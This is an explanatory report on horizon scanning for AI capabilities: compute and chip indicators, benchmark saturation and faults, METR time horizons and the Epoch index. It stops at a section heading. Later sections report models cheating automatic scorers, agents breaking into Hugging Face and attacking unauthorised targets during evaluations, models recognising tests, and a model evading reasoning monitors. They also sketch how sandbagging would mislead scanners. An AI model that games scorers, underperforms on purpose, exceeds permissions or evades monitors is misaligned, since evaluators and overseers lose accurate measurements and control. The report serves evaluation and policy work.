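# Horizon Scanning for AI Capabilities: Indicators, Sources, Programmes and Predictive Record

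## What is horizon scanning for AI capabilities?

Horizon scanning for AI capabilities is the systematic, repeated search of many sources for early signs of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will soon be able to do. Analysts read research papers, test results, hardware orders and job advertisements, and talk to staff at AI companies. They aim to give governments, and anyone else who will have to respond to a new capability, some time to prepare. They focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date.

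Health services also use horizon scanning to find new drugs and medical devices, and ecologists use it to find threats from invasive species. Cuhls (2019), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, gives the European Commission's definition, a "systematic outlook to detect early signs of potentially important developments". The search can cover any subject or only one field. The UK government's *Review of Cross-Government Horizon Scanning* (2012) limits it to threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities "beyond the Parliamentary term", and the Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight 2025* (2025) keeps that wording. This limit suits AI poorly, because a capability can go from a research paper to a product in much less than the five years a British parliament can last.

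People use the term "horizon scanning" loosely. In 2012, British reviewers found that practitioners used it for a single technique, while senior officials used it for any analysis that looks beyond the present. The reviewers thought this confusion might partly explain why earlier attempts to bring scanning into government decisions had failed. Similarly, according to *Trouble on the horizon*, many studies of invasive species are called horizon scanning although they only gather near-term information.

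Few bodies call themselves AI horizon scanning programmes, but many do this work, so this report classifies them by function rather than name. They include government institutes that test models, university centres, independent groups that track chips and test scores, and intelligence research programmes such as FUSE, an American effort to find emerging topics in scientific papers and patents.

### One signal, from source to report

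Much of the written method for horizon scanning comes from health care. *Models of integrated care for older people with frailty* lists the steps used by the EuroScan Network, a group of agencies that watch for new health technologies. The steps are signal detection, filtration, prioritisation, assessment, dissemination and updating. An invented case shows what people do at each step.

Suppose a chemical safety ministry wants to know whether AI systems will soon be able to run an ordinary chemistry laboratory unattended. Its analysts first choose sources, such as preprint servers (where researchers post papers before peer review), patent filings, conference programmes, funding announcements and the product notes of robot makers. The right mix depends on how far ahead they want to look. In *Horizon Scanning for Medical Technologies*, Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Mkwashi and colleagues (2026) recommend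 patents, preclinical research and conference papers for technologies far from the market, and late-stage trials and regulators' records for those close to it. They also warn that the earliest signals are the most abundant and the least predictable. Technologies close to the market are harder to track in AI than in medicine, because AI developers leave much less public evidence before release than medical device makers, who usually go through trials and regulatory filings before the first sale.

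Analysts then run a search, which they keep broad because they cannot assess items it misses. In the invented case, a month of queries returns 6,000 items. One is a preprint from early March in which a small university group reports that an AI model controlling a standard robot arm completed 14 of 20 unfamiliar chemical procedures overnight.

Filtering cuts the 6,000 items to perhaps 100 by removing duplicates and applying written criteria. Real programmes are just as selective. Cuhls's European Commission study of 27 scanning activities describes NOSEit, a Romanian programme in which 17 master's students worked in pairs on a game-like platform to judge 17,000 news items a month. They accepted about 2% as weak signals and chose 30, or roughly one item in 570, as the month's best.

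Software can take over some of this reading. In *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence*, Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that ranks documents higher when their text resembles items a person has already marked as relevant. In theory, it cut manual reading by about 65% while still finding 95% of the relevant items. The saving fell to 20% once the team added a rule for deciding when to stop. Scanners need such a rule in practice because they can't know when they have found 95% of the relevant items without reading everything.

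Assessment is the part that needs specialists. Two chemists and a roboticist read the preprint and ask whether the procedures were really new to the system, whether the preprint leaves out failed runs, and whether anyone else could repeat the result. They can record their view on a form like the one in the Government Office for Science's *Horizon Scanning* (2024), which has scores from 1 to 5 for scale of impact and for certainty, and a space for the time horizon. They settle on 4 for impact, 2 for certainty and a time horizon of "next five years".

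In April the ministry receives a one-page report with those scores, the reasons for them and a list of events that would change them. In June a second laboratory repeats the experiment, and the analysts raise the certainty score to 3. Cuhls limits scanning to supplying information. Working out what to do with that information is part of what she calls foresight, a structured debate about possible futures that prepares decisions. She found that organisations often make too little use of the results of their scans.

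Scanners also tend to document their work poorly. In *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues (2026) checked 17 reports from their own institution, the UK's national centre for scanning health innovations, against a 35-item checklist. Only 38% of the reports properly described the search strategy, and none formally assessed how certain the evidence was. The team notes that such an assessment may not make sense for very early technologies. Even so, a reader who knows neither how the search was done nor how confident the scanners were cannot later work out how often they were right.

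### Signals, indicators, forecasts and evaluations

The preprint in the example is a signal, a single observation that may point to a coming advance. An indicator is a quantity that someone defines in advance and tracks over time, expecting it to change before or when the capability arrives. The ministry could create one by recording each quarter how many of the 20 procedures the best published system completes.

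Many AI indicators are based on benchmarks or compute. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Compute is the computation used to train or run an AI system, and the hardware that supplies it.

Lead time is the interval between a signal and the advance it pointed to. If, in May of the following year, a company starts selling a system that can run the laboratory, the March preprint had a lead time of 14 months. The ministry, which heard in April, had 13 months to act.

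Forecasting assigns a probability to a stated event, such as a 30% chance that a commercial system will complete 18 of the 20 procedures by a given date. Anyone can check on that date whether the event has happened. The Government Office for Science contrasts scanning with traditional forecasting, which it says relies on past trends and assumes that the world will stay broadly the same. This criticism is fair when forecasters only extrapolate from old data, but less fair when they revise their probabilities as new evidence comes in. Scanning is one way to supply that evidence.

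Evaluation means testing a particular system. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does this with frontier models. An evaluator who tests a model on the 20 procedures learns far more about that model than a scanner can learn from a preprint, but the model has to exist first, so the lead time is short.

A programme can combine scanning, forecasting and evaluation. Scanning identifies a possible development and suggests a question precise enough to forecast. Forecasters estimate how likely the event is and how soon it might happen, which helps managers decide how to use limited testing time. Evaluators test the relevant models as they become available, and their results become new signals for the scan.

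### Why rare events produce many false alarms

Precision and recall measure how well a set of warnings performed. Precision is the share of warnings that came true, and recall is the share of real advances that were preceded by a warning. Improving one tends to worsen the other, and this trade-off is severe when the events are rare.

Suppose that 10,000 items reach a programme in a year and that 20 of them announce an important advance. The analysts use a good filter. It flags 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags only 5% of the other 9,980. But 5% of 9,980 is 499, so the programme issues 517 warnings of which 18 are right. Recall is 90% and precision is 3.5%. The analysts can demand stronger evidence, so that the filter wrongly flags only 0.2% of the irrelevant items, at the price of missing more real ones:

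| Rule | Correct warnings | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 18 | 499 | 2 | 3.5% | 90% |
| Strict | 12 | 20 | 8 | 37.5% | 60% |

Most warnings are wrong even under the strict rule. Whether it is the better rule depends on how much harm false alarms and misses do. If a false alarm wastes an analyst's afternoon and a miss leaves a ministry unprepared for something dangerous, 499 false alarms may be acceptable, but they are too many if every warning goes to a minister.

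Precision or recall alone can make a programme look better than it is. An office that flagged all 10,000 items, for example, would have perfect recall. The Critical Success Index avoids this by dividing correct warnings by the sum of correct warnings, false alarms and misses. Recall is much harder to measure than precision because someone has to list the advances that happened, including those the programme missed.

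### The case for government monitoring

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) is an early and detailed argument that governments should do this work for AI. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark was at the AI company Anthropic. The paper starts with a list of surprises to which governments reacted late: the spread of face recognition through private firms, convincing fake videos, and biased commercial software. The underlying technologies had been in research and development for well over a decade, and the field publishes many papers, datasets and benchmark scores. Whittlestone and Clark concluded that most of the information was available but governments had no permanent system for collecting it, and that convening experts whenever a problem arose was too slow.

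Measurement is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring is measuring it continually to detect changes. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit, was a single measurement, which found that commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A government that ran such tests continually would know whether the gap was closing. It could also compare trends and notice, for example, that AI tools for attacking computer systems were improving faster than tools for defending them.

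They wanted governments to track two things. The first is the capabilities and effects of systems already in use, including bias and robustness. The second, which is closer to horizon scanning, is the development of new capabilities: how many papers each subfield produces, how fast its benchmark scores rise, how much compute, data, talent and money go into it, and how mature the technology is in areas such as medical diagnosis or security. Some of these measures are more useful in combination. A subfield with many papers and flat scores is probably stuck, while one with rising scores and few papers may deserve more funding. They considered compute especially important for early warning, because the harm or benefit that a language model can do grows with the computation behind it, and a government that knows where the most compute is being used knows roughly who will build the most capable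 systems.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that "some version" of three things would follow if governments did nothing. Companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to release AI technology that harms others. The gap in knowledge between governments and companies would widen, so new products would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried, badly informed laws. Other interests would do the monitoring instead, most likely through bodies funded by companies and serving commercial ends.

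Under the paper's scheme, governments would not seek privileged access to company information, which limits how much warning they could get. Officials would examine commercially available systems as ordinary customers do, although the paper allows for some confidential sharing about security threats. Customers first see a capability on the day it goes on sale. Any earlier warning has to come from papers, benchmarks and inputs, so the plan works only as long as companies keep publishing.

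Two years later that assumption looked weaker. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a review of government monitoring by a British research institute, points out that OpenAI had released its model GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, its hardware, its training compute or how the company had built the dataset. OpenAI cited competition and safety. The institute also surveyed the trackers that already existed, and most of them depended on public information or on volunteers:

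| Tracker (as of 2023) | Who runs it | Frequency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | Venture capitalists | Yearly | Dates quickly; may reflect investors' concerns |
| AI Index | Stanford University | Yearly | Dates quickly |
| Epoch's database of over 500 models | Non-profit group | Live | Misses unreleased and undocumented models |
| AI Incident Database | Non-profit group | As reports arrive | Skews towards publicised failures |
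| Metaculus forecasts | Forecasting company | Continuous | Few forecasters on some questions; past lean towards dates that were too early |
| AI Watch | European Commission | Yearly index | Covers mainly Europe; no live data |

The survey is only a loose test of the 2021 predictions, because Whittlestone and Clark gave no dates or thresholds for scoring them. GPT-4 is consistent with their prediction that the gap in knowledge would widen. There is less support for their prediction that commercial interests would take over monitoring. Investors ran one prominent tracker, but a university, non-profit groups and a public body ran others.

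The Ada Lovelace Institute went further than Whittlestone and Clark on access. It argued that only governments can compel disclosure, and that they should consider standard, mandatory reporting of facts such as training compute. The institute accepted that companies sometimes have good reason for secrecy, since publication can help competitors or criminals. It therefore proposed that companies disclose information confidentially and receive early guidance from regulators in return. If companies did not volunteer, it proposed a legal duty to disclose for systems above some threshold of risk.

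By then, the British government had proposed a central function called "horizon scanning" in a white paper of March 2023, but did not expect to set it up for more than a year. The institute urged it to start small pilots immediately. It suggested that the government regularly collect data on compute and ask developers to report plans for large training runs. It cautioned that more efficient training could make compute a poorer guide in future. It did not say how much notice officials would need or what they could do with it.

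## Which indicators do programmes watch, and when does each stop working?

A company that builds a frontier model first raises money, hires researchers, orders chips and builds or rents a data centre. It then trains the model, tests it and releases it, and customers find uses for it. Programmes track indicators at every stage. Early indicators give the most notice and the least detail. A half-built data centre shows that its owner will soon be able to train a larger model, but not what that model will do. Usage figures are much more specific, but analysts get them only after the capability has arrived.

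| Stage | Typical indicators | Rough lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Chip sales, data centres under construction, company spending, hiring | Months to about two years | No information on which capability will appear |
| Training | Estimated training compute | About zero, since most estimates follow release | Companies withhold the figures |
| Tests | Benchmarks, time horizon, combined indexes | Weeks to months with pre-release access, otherwise none | Models outgrow the tests |
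| Use | Adoption, revenue, work completed inside companies | None | Companies hold most of the data |

These lead times are based on the order of events, not on a record of past warnings. The two-year figure reflects how far ahead builders plan. In June 2026, the non-profit research group Epoch AI could chart the capacity of the largest data centres through 2028. Analysts can get earlier warning by extrapolating a trend, if the trend holds. Research papers can appear before all four stages, and a developer's records of how much of its research AI does can show a change before any product appears. Outsiders need other methods to collect these papers and records.

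*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked, finds that compute trends, capital spending and scaling laws have real predictive value. Compute trends follow from the economics of hardware. Capital spending reflects informed bets, because investors lose money when they are wrong. Scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it, have been fairly regular. The review still recommends watching several indicators together, because each one fails in a different way.

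### Chips, data centres, money and staff

To turn chip sales into an indicator, analysts estimate how many chips of each type manufacturers sold in a quarter, multiply each number by that type's speed, and express the total in units of one standard chip, usually Nvidia's H100. A simple count would miss gains in the power of each chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 65% more than in the previous quarter, but the chips' combined computing power doubled, to two million H100-equivalents, because Broadcom was moving to more powerful models.

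On this measure, the computing power that manufacturers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The record size for a data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Neither figure shows which developers are about to train which models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the leading developers, used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so world capacity could double without any of the new chips going to a frontier training run.

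Epoch AI therefore also estimates each company's spending. It puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. These estimates are more useful to a scanner, but they include the cost of serving customers, so a company whose products sell well will spend more on compute whether or not it trains a larger model. Hiring is even harder to interpret. Job advertisements for robotics researchers show what a company wants to work on, but little about whether the work is succeeding.

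Hardware totals also leave out gains in efficiency, so anyone tracking only chips can underestimate how much work AI systems can do. The Ada Lovelace Institute raised this concern about training models, but it also applies to running them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while the compute behind it grew 2.6-fold.

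METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, found a larger gap in a study it spent 11 weeks on inside Anthropic in 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks almost twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. If METR is right, someone watching Anthropic's hardware would have missed the change. Outsiders can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

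### Estimating training compute

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two main ways to estimate the figure when a developer does not publish it. Analysts can count the operations that the model's design requires, or they can work from the hardware used and how long it ran.

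Counting operations takes two numbers, the model's parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Training then runs backwards through the model to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4. If the developer trains on the same data several times, each pass counts again. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, analysts count only the active ones.

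Epoch AI's *Estimation* works through the original transformer, the 2017 model whose design most language models still follow. It had about 213 million parameters and trained for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens in total. The formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch AI's more careful layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in tables that convert words to numbers. The model looks these values up instead of calculating with them, and without them the formula gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸.

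The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chip's maximum speed and its utilisation, the share of that speed achieved in training. Utilisation in large runs is typically 30–50%, because chips spend time waiting for data. OpenAI reported training its image model iGPT-L for roughly 2,500 V100-days, where a V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day. A V100 can perform up to 125 × 10¹² operations a second and a day has 86,400 seconds, so at 30% utilisation the total is about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation.

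Both methods need facts that developers have increasingly kept private. Epoch AI bases some entries in its database on leaks, or on statements as vague as "months" of training. It labels an entry "confident" if it is 90% sure that the estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 31. GPT-4's entry is speculative because the estimate relies on second-hand reports. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have, a factor of 31 equals almost four years of growth. A speculative entry can help to show a trend over a decade, but it cannot establish which of two rival models used more compute.

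When Epoch AI has no better way to estimate a model's compute, it works backwards from test scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to models whose compute it knows, then reads off how much compute a model with a given score probably needed. This gives an estimate even for a secretive developer, but it defeats much of the purpose, because the compute figure was supposed to help predict those scores. Epoch AI tells users to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute relates to benchmark results.

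Even a perfect figure for training compute would leave out improvements made after training. Developers and customers build scaffolds, software that gives a model tools, keeps track of its work and splits a job into steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared agents on software tasks. In late 2024, agents using the best scaffolds built by outsiders had an average success rate almost 40% higher than that of the best model at the time with a minimal scaffold. A new model with a basic scaffold usually did no better than the previous generation's best agent. The gap between the best scaffolds and minimal ones has since narrowed, and the institute does not know why.

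### Saturated benchmarks

Benchmarks measure performance directly and are the clearest indicator available until the best models solve nearly every task. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and recent ones have saturated sooner.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned, is an extreme case because it lasted only 14 months. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the problems changed, but the corrections cannot account for most of the rise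 of more than 90 points.

A test can also go from too hard to too easy with almost nothing in between. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing hacking skills, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra, the immediate predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, had succeeded in every run it finished. A test on which one model scores zero and the next scores 100% gives no warning, although it can confirm an important change.

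One response is to score partial progress, such as how many stages of an attack the model completes, so that scores rise before the model fully succeeds. Sarma and colleagues recommend continuous replacement: benchmarks with new questions every month, tests that software generates at the moment of use, and question sets under strict access controls. These measures mainly stop models from learning the answers in advance. They help less once models are good enough to solve the problems. People then have to keep writing harder ones, and five months of such work on Zero Energy delayed the problem only briefly.

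### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source software projects. A model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. The benchmark was the standard measure of coding ability until OpenAI audited it in February 2026.

The auditors looked at 138 problems that models often failed. As The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower scores, while memorised answers raise them. A programme that saw scores level off could not know whether the models had stopped improving or had solved everything that the tests would accept. OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value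 as a measure of coding ability, and in September 2026 Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

OpenAI chose problems that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 problems. Its method was still sensible, because faults that reject correct answers should be most common among problems that good models keep failing. FrontierMath had errors too, and Epoch AI's June 2026 update dealt with them in 42% of all its problems, including those in the easier tiers. Corrections make current scores more trustworthy, but the new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones, and an indicator needs comparable scores to track progress. The best repair is to run old models again on the corrected tasks, if developers still offer those models.

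### The same model with two scores

Anyone who tests a model has to choose a harness, the software that presents the tasks, passes on the model's actions and controls what the model can remember. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without written instructions, this choice changed GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported both scores in September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It got the lower score with a standard harness it uses for every developer's models, and the higher one with a harness that includes OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers.

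The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models. This is reasonable, because otherwise a difference between two models could come from the software around them. But a scanner who wants to know what people will soon be able to do should care more about the 99.9%, since customers will use whatever setup works best. Programmes need to track both figures in separate series. If an analyst compared last year's standard score with this year's best-harness score, a change of software would look like a jump in capability.

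Small differences in setup can also affect comparisons between models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model was used. The companies' models also ran at different reasoning settings. The missing tasks make up 7% of the test, so the choice of tasks might explain part of the lead.

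### How METR computes a time horizon

A benchmark score such as 60% has no obvious meaning outside the benchmark. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with other METR colleagues, proposed a unit that people understand, the time a task takes a skilled human. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it starts to fail. It has become one of the most widely shared indicators in the field. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's critique *Against the METR graph*.

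METR first times professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to do each task as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable timing and uses expert estimates, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

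The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The curve is logistic, an S-shape that falls from near 100% on short tasks to near zero on long ones. With human time *t* on a logarithmic scale, one can write it as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls off. When *t* equals *h* the formula gives one half. Take an invented model with *h* of two hours and *b* of 1. It succeeds 50% of the time on two-hour tasks, 80% on 30-minute tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. If *b* were 2, the 50% value would stay at two hours and the 80% value would rise to one hour. METR does not report a 99% value, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

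People often misread time horizons. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so its chance on a particular task may be much higher or lower. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's two-hour tasks are ones a new hire or freelancer could do in that time, and an employee who already knows the project would be faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack.

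The human times are a weak point because METR's calculation treats each one as exact, even when few people attempted the task, and ignores the people who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), carries these uncertainties through to the final figures. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all models alike shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope could change if METR had used more skilled people for harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had. AI wrote practically all the code for this analysis, but ErnestScribbler has published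 it for others to check.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. In January 2026 METR (2026) recalculated its estimates with a larger set of tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours and 17 minutes to 3 hours and 34 minutes, although the model had not changed. The new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error, which shows how wide those margins were. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent estimates by up to 20%.

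### When the tasks are too short

METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Models soon reached that length. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is wide because, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, and it had almost none that were longer. It now warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable.

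Longer tasks are expensive to add. Timing three experts on a 40-hour task means paying for 120 hours of skilled work, and some of the experts may fail. METR could instead use expert estimates of task length, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it applied METR's method to hacking tasks. Estimates cost far less, but they weaken the link to observed human performance that made the measure attractive.

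Cheating also makes it hard to measure a model's time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by looking for ways to satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the task. METR uses software and human reviewers to catch such runs, but it still has to decide how to count them. In June 2026, it calculated a time horizon of 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours with cheating counted as success, and 71 hours under a third treatment. METR said that none of these was a robust measurement.

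Failure seems the natural score for a run that cheats, because the model has not done the work, but it might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. Counting the run as a success overstates the model's ability to do useful work, although finding a flaw in the scorer also takes some skill. Having few long tasks probably widened the spread between the resulting values, because rescoring a few runs on those tasks can move the 50% point a long way. The values differ by a factor of more than 20, so a scanner should not chart any one of them without the others.

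METR published a new version of its time horizon measure in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that depend on judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The added tasks address the shortage of long tasks and the suspicion that a measure made of neatly scored tasks overstated the models' abilities. They are harder to score consistently, since people have to judge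 the results.

### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

When one benchmark saturates and another replaces it, a scanner is left with two unconnected series. The Epoch Capabilities Index connects them using a method from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then uses a computer to find the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The expected score is

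score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

so a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 60% on a hard one. A middle model, tested on both, scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 10% on the hard one. With every slope set to 1, the formula puts the middle model 2.2 units above the old one, the hard benchmark 2.2 units above the middle model, and the new model 0.4 units above the hard benchmark. The new model is therefore 4.8 units ahead of the old one. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

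An index that combines dozens of benchmarks can outlast any one of them, and a single faulty test distorts it less. It needs a steady supply of tests that the best models find hard. If every benchmark were close to saturation, the index would have to rank the newest models by the few remaining problems, some of which might be faulty. Existing scores also shift slightly when new results are added. OpenAI's o1, for example, scores 142.3 in one Epoch AI table and 142.7 in a later one.

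A rise from 140 to 150 on the index may not be the same gain in usefulness as a rise from 150 to 160, because the spacing depends on the formula and the choice of benchmarks. The benchmarks tend to cover subjects that are easy to mark. Epoch AI looked for signs of faster progress and found them in three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can therefore train models by trial and error. It cautioned that progress on other kinds of work might not have sped up as much. METR gave a similar warning about its Anthropic figure, which comes from an index of easily checked tasks. Because the index and the time horizon both rely on the same kinds of task, a faster rise in both is weaker confirmation that progress has sped up than it seems.

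### When a model recognises a test

Every score discussed so far relies on a model behaving in a test as it would in ordinary use. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently. It might be more careful, try to exploit the scorer, or deliberately do badly (sandbagging).

A model that recognises tests could mislead a scanner. Suppose an older model can do 40% of a set of dangerous tasks, does not recognise tests, and scores 40%. Its successor can do 70%, but it recognises the test and deliberately fails half of the tasks it could have done, so it scores 35% and the indicator falls even though the capability has risen. More attempts will not correct the error, because the model deliberately fails tasks each time. Recognition can also raise scores, if the model puts more effort into a test than into ordinary work or finds a loophole in the marking.

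The UK AI Security Institute found that some models could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to, but at the time of its trends report it had no evidence of any model doing so spontaneously. Models more often recognise that they are being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which reports more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model also scored slightly lower on one group of biological tests. Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging here, but such a small drop could equally be chance or a side effect of training.

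Tests of good behaviour have the same problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing an impossible task will attack targets it has no permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be much better behaved, but it might also have scored 0% because it recognised the test. Mowshowitz describes it as already highly aware of tests.

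Evaluators can make tests more realistic, or read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has identified a possible test, but both methods have limits. Realistic tests cost more and become less effective as models improve, and a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. In some tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A cautious programme will treat a capability score as a minimum, as the institute did with its Zero Energy results.

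### Real use

Records of real use avoid some of these problems because they cover ordinary work instead of exercises. Programmes can track how many firms adopt AI, how much customers pay for it, or what they trust it to do. The UK AI Security Institute has found people giving AI agents increasingly consequential jobs, such as transferring financial assets. But adoption comes after the capability and also depends on price, habit and law, so slow adoption does not show that a model is weak.

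Detailed records from inside companies are more informative. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart, and forecasts that build on it, with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. He found that models handled much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks implied. The gap widened between June and October 2026, when OpenAI's internal horizon at the 80% success level grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. Naam attributes the gap to benchmark builders picking tasks that a computer can mark and leaving out the messier part of the job.

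METR's own research supports part of this, since its agents did substantially worse when people judged all of their work than when automatic tests did. But company records have their own selection problem. Staff decide which tasks to give a model and may choose harder ones as it improves, which would hold down the success rate even as the model got better. Five months is also a short period for judging a growth rate. Naam makes a good case that test-based horizons overstate what models can do unaided in an office, but a weaker one about how fast the gap is growing. His comparison includes little about Anthropic, which had not published similarly detailed data.

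## How are warning signs and alarm levels chosen in advance?

A programme that watches dozens of indicators will usually find that at least one has recently jumped. Suppose it tracks 50, and each has a 5% chance per quarter of a misleading jump caused by a faulty test or a change in the testing software. If the jumps are independent, the chance of at least one in a quarter is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. To turn the indicators into a warning system, someone has to decide beforehand which ones matter, what value triggers an alarm and how people should respond.

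Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) found in *Artificial Canaries* that existing trackers recorded many kinds of progress without first trying systematically to work out which mattered most. They also found that expert surveys gave dates for distant events but no advice on what to watch for in the meantime.

### Choosing canaries

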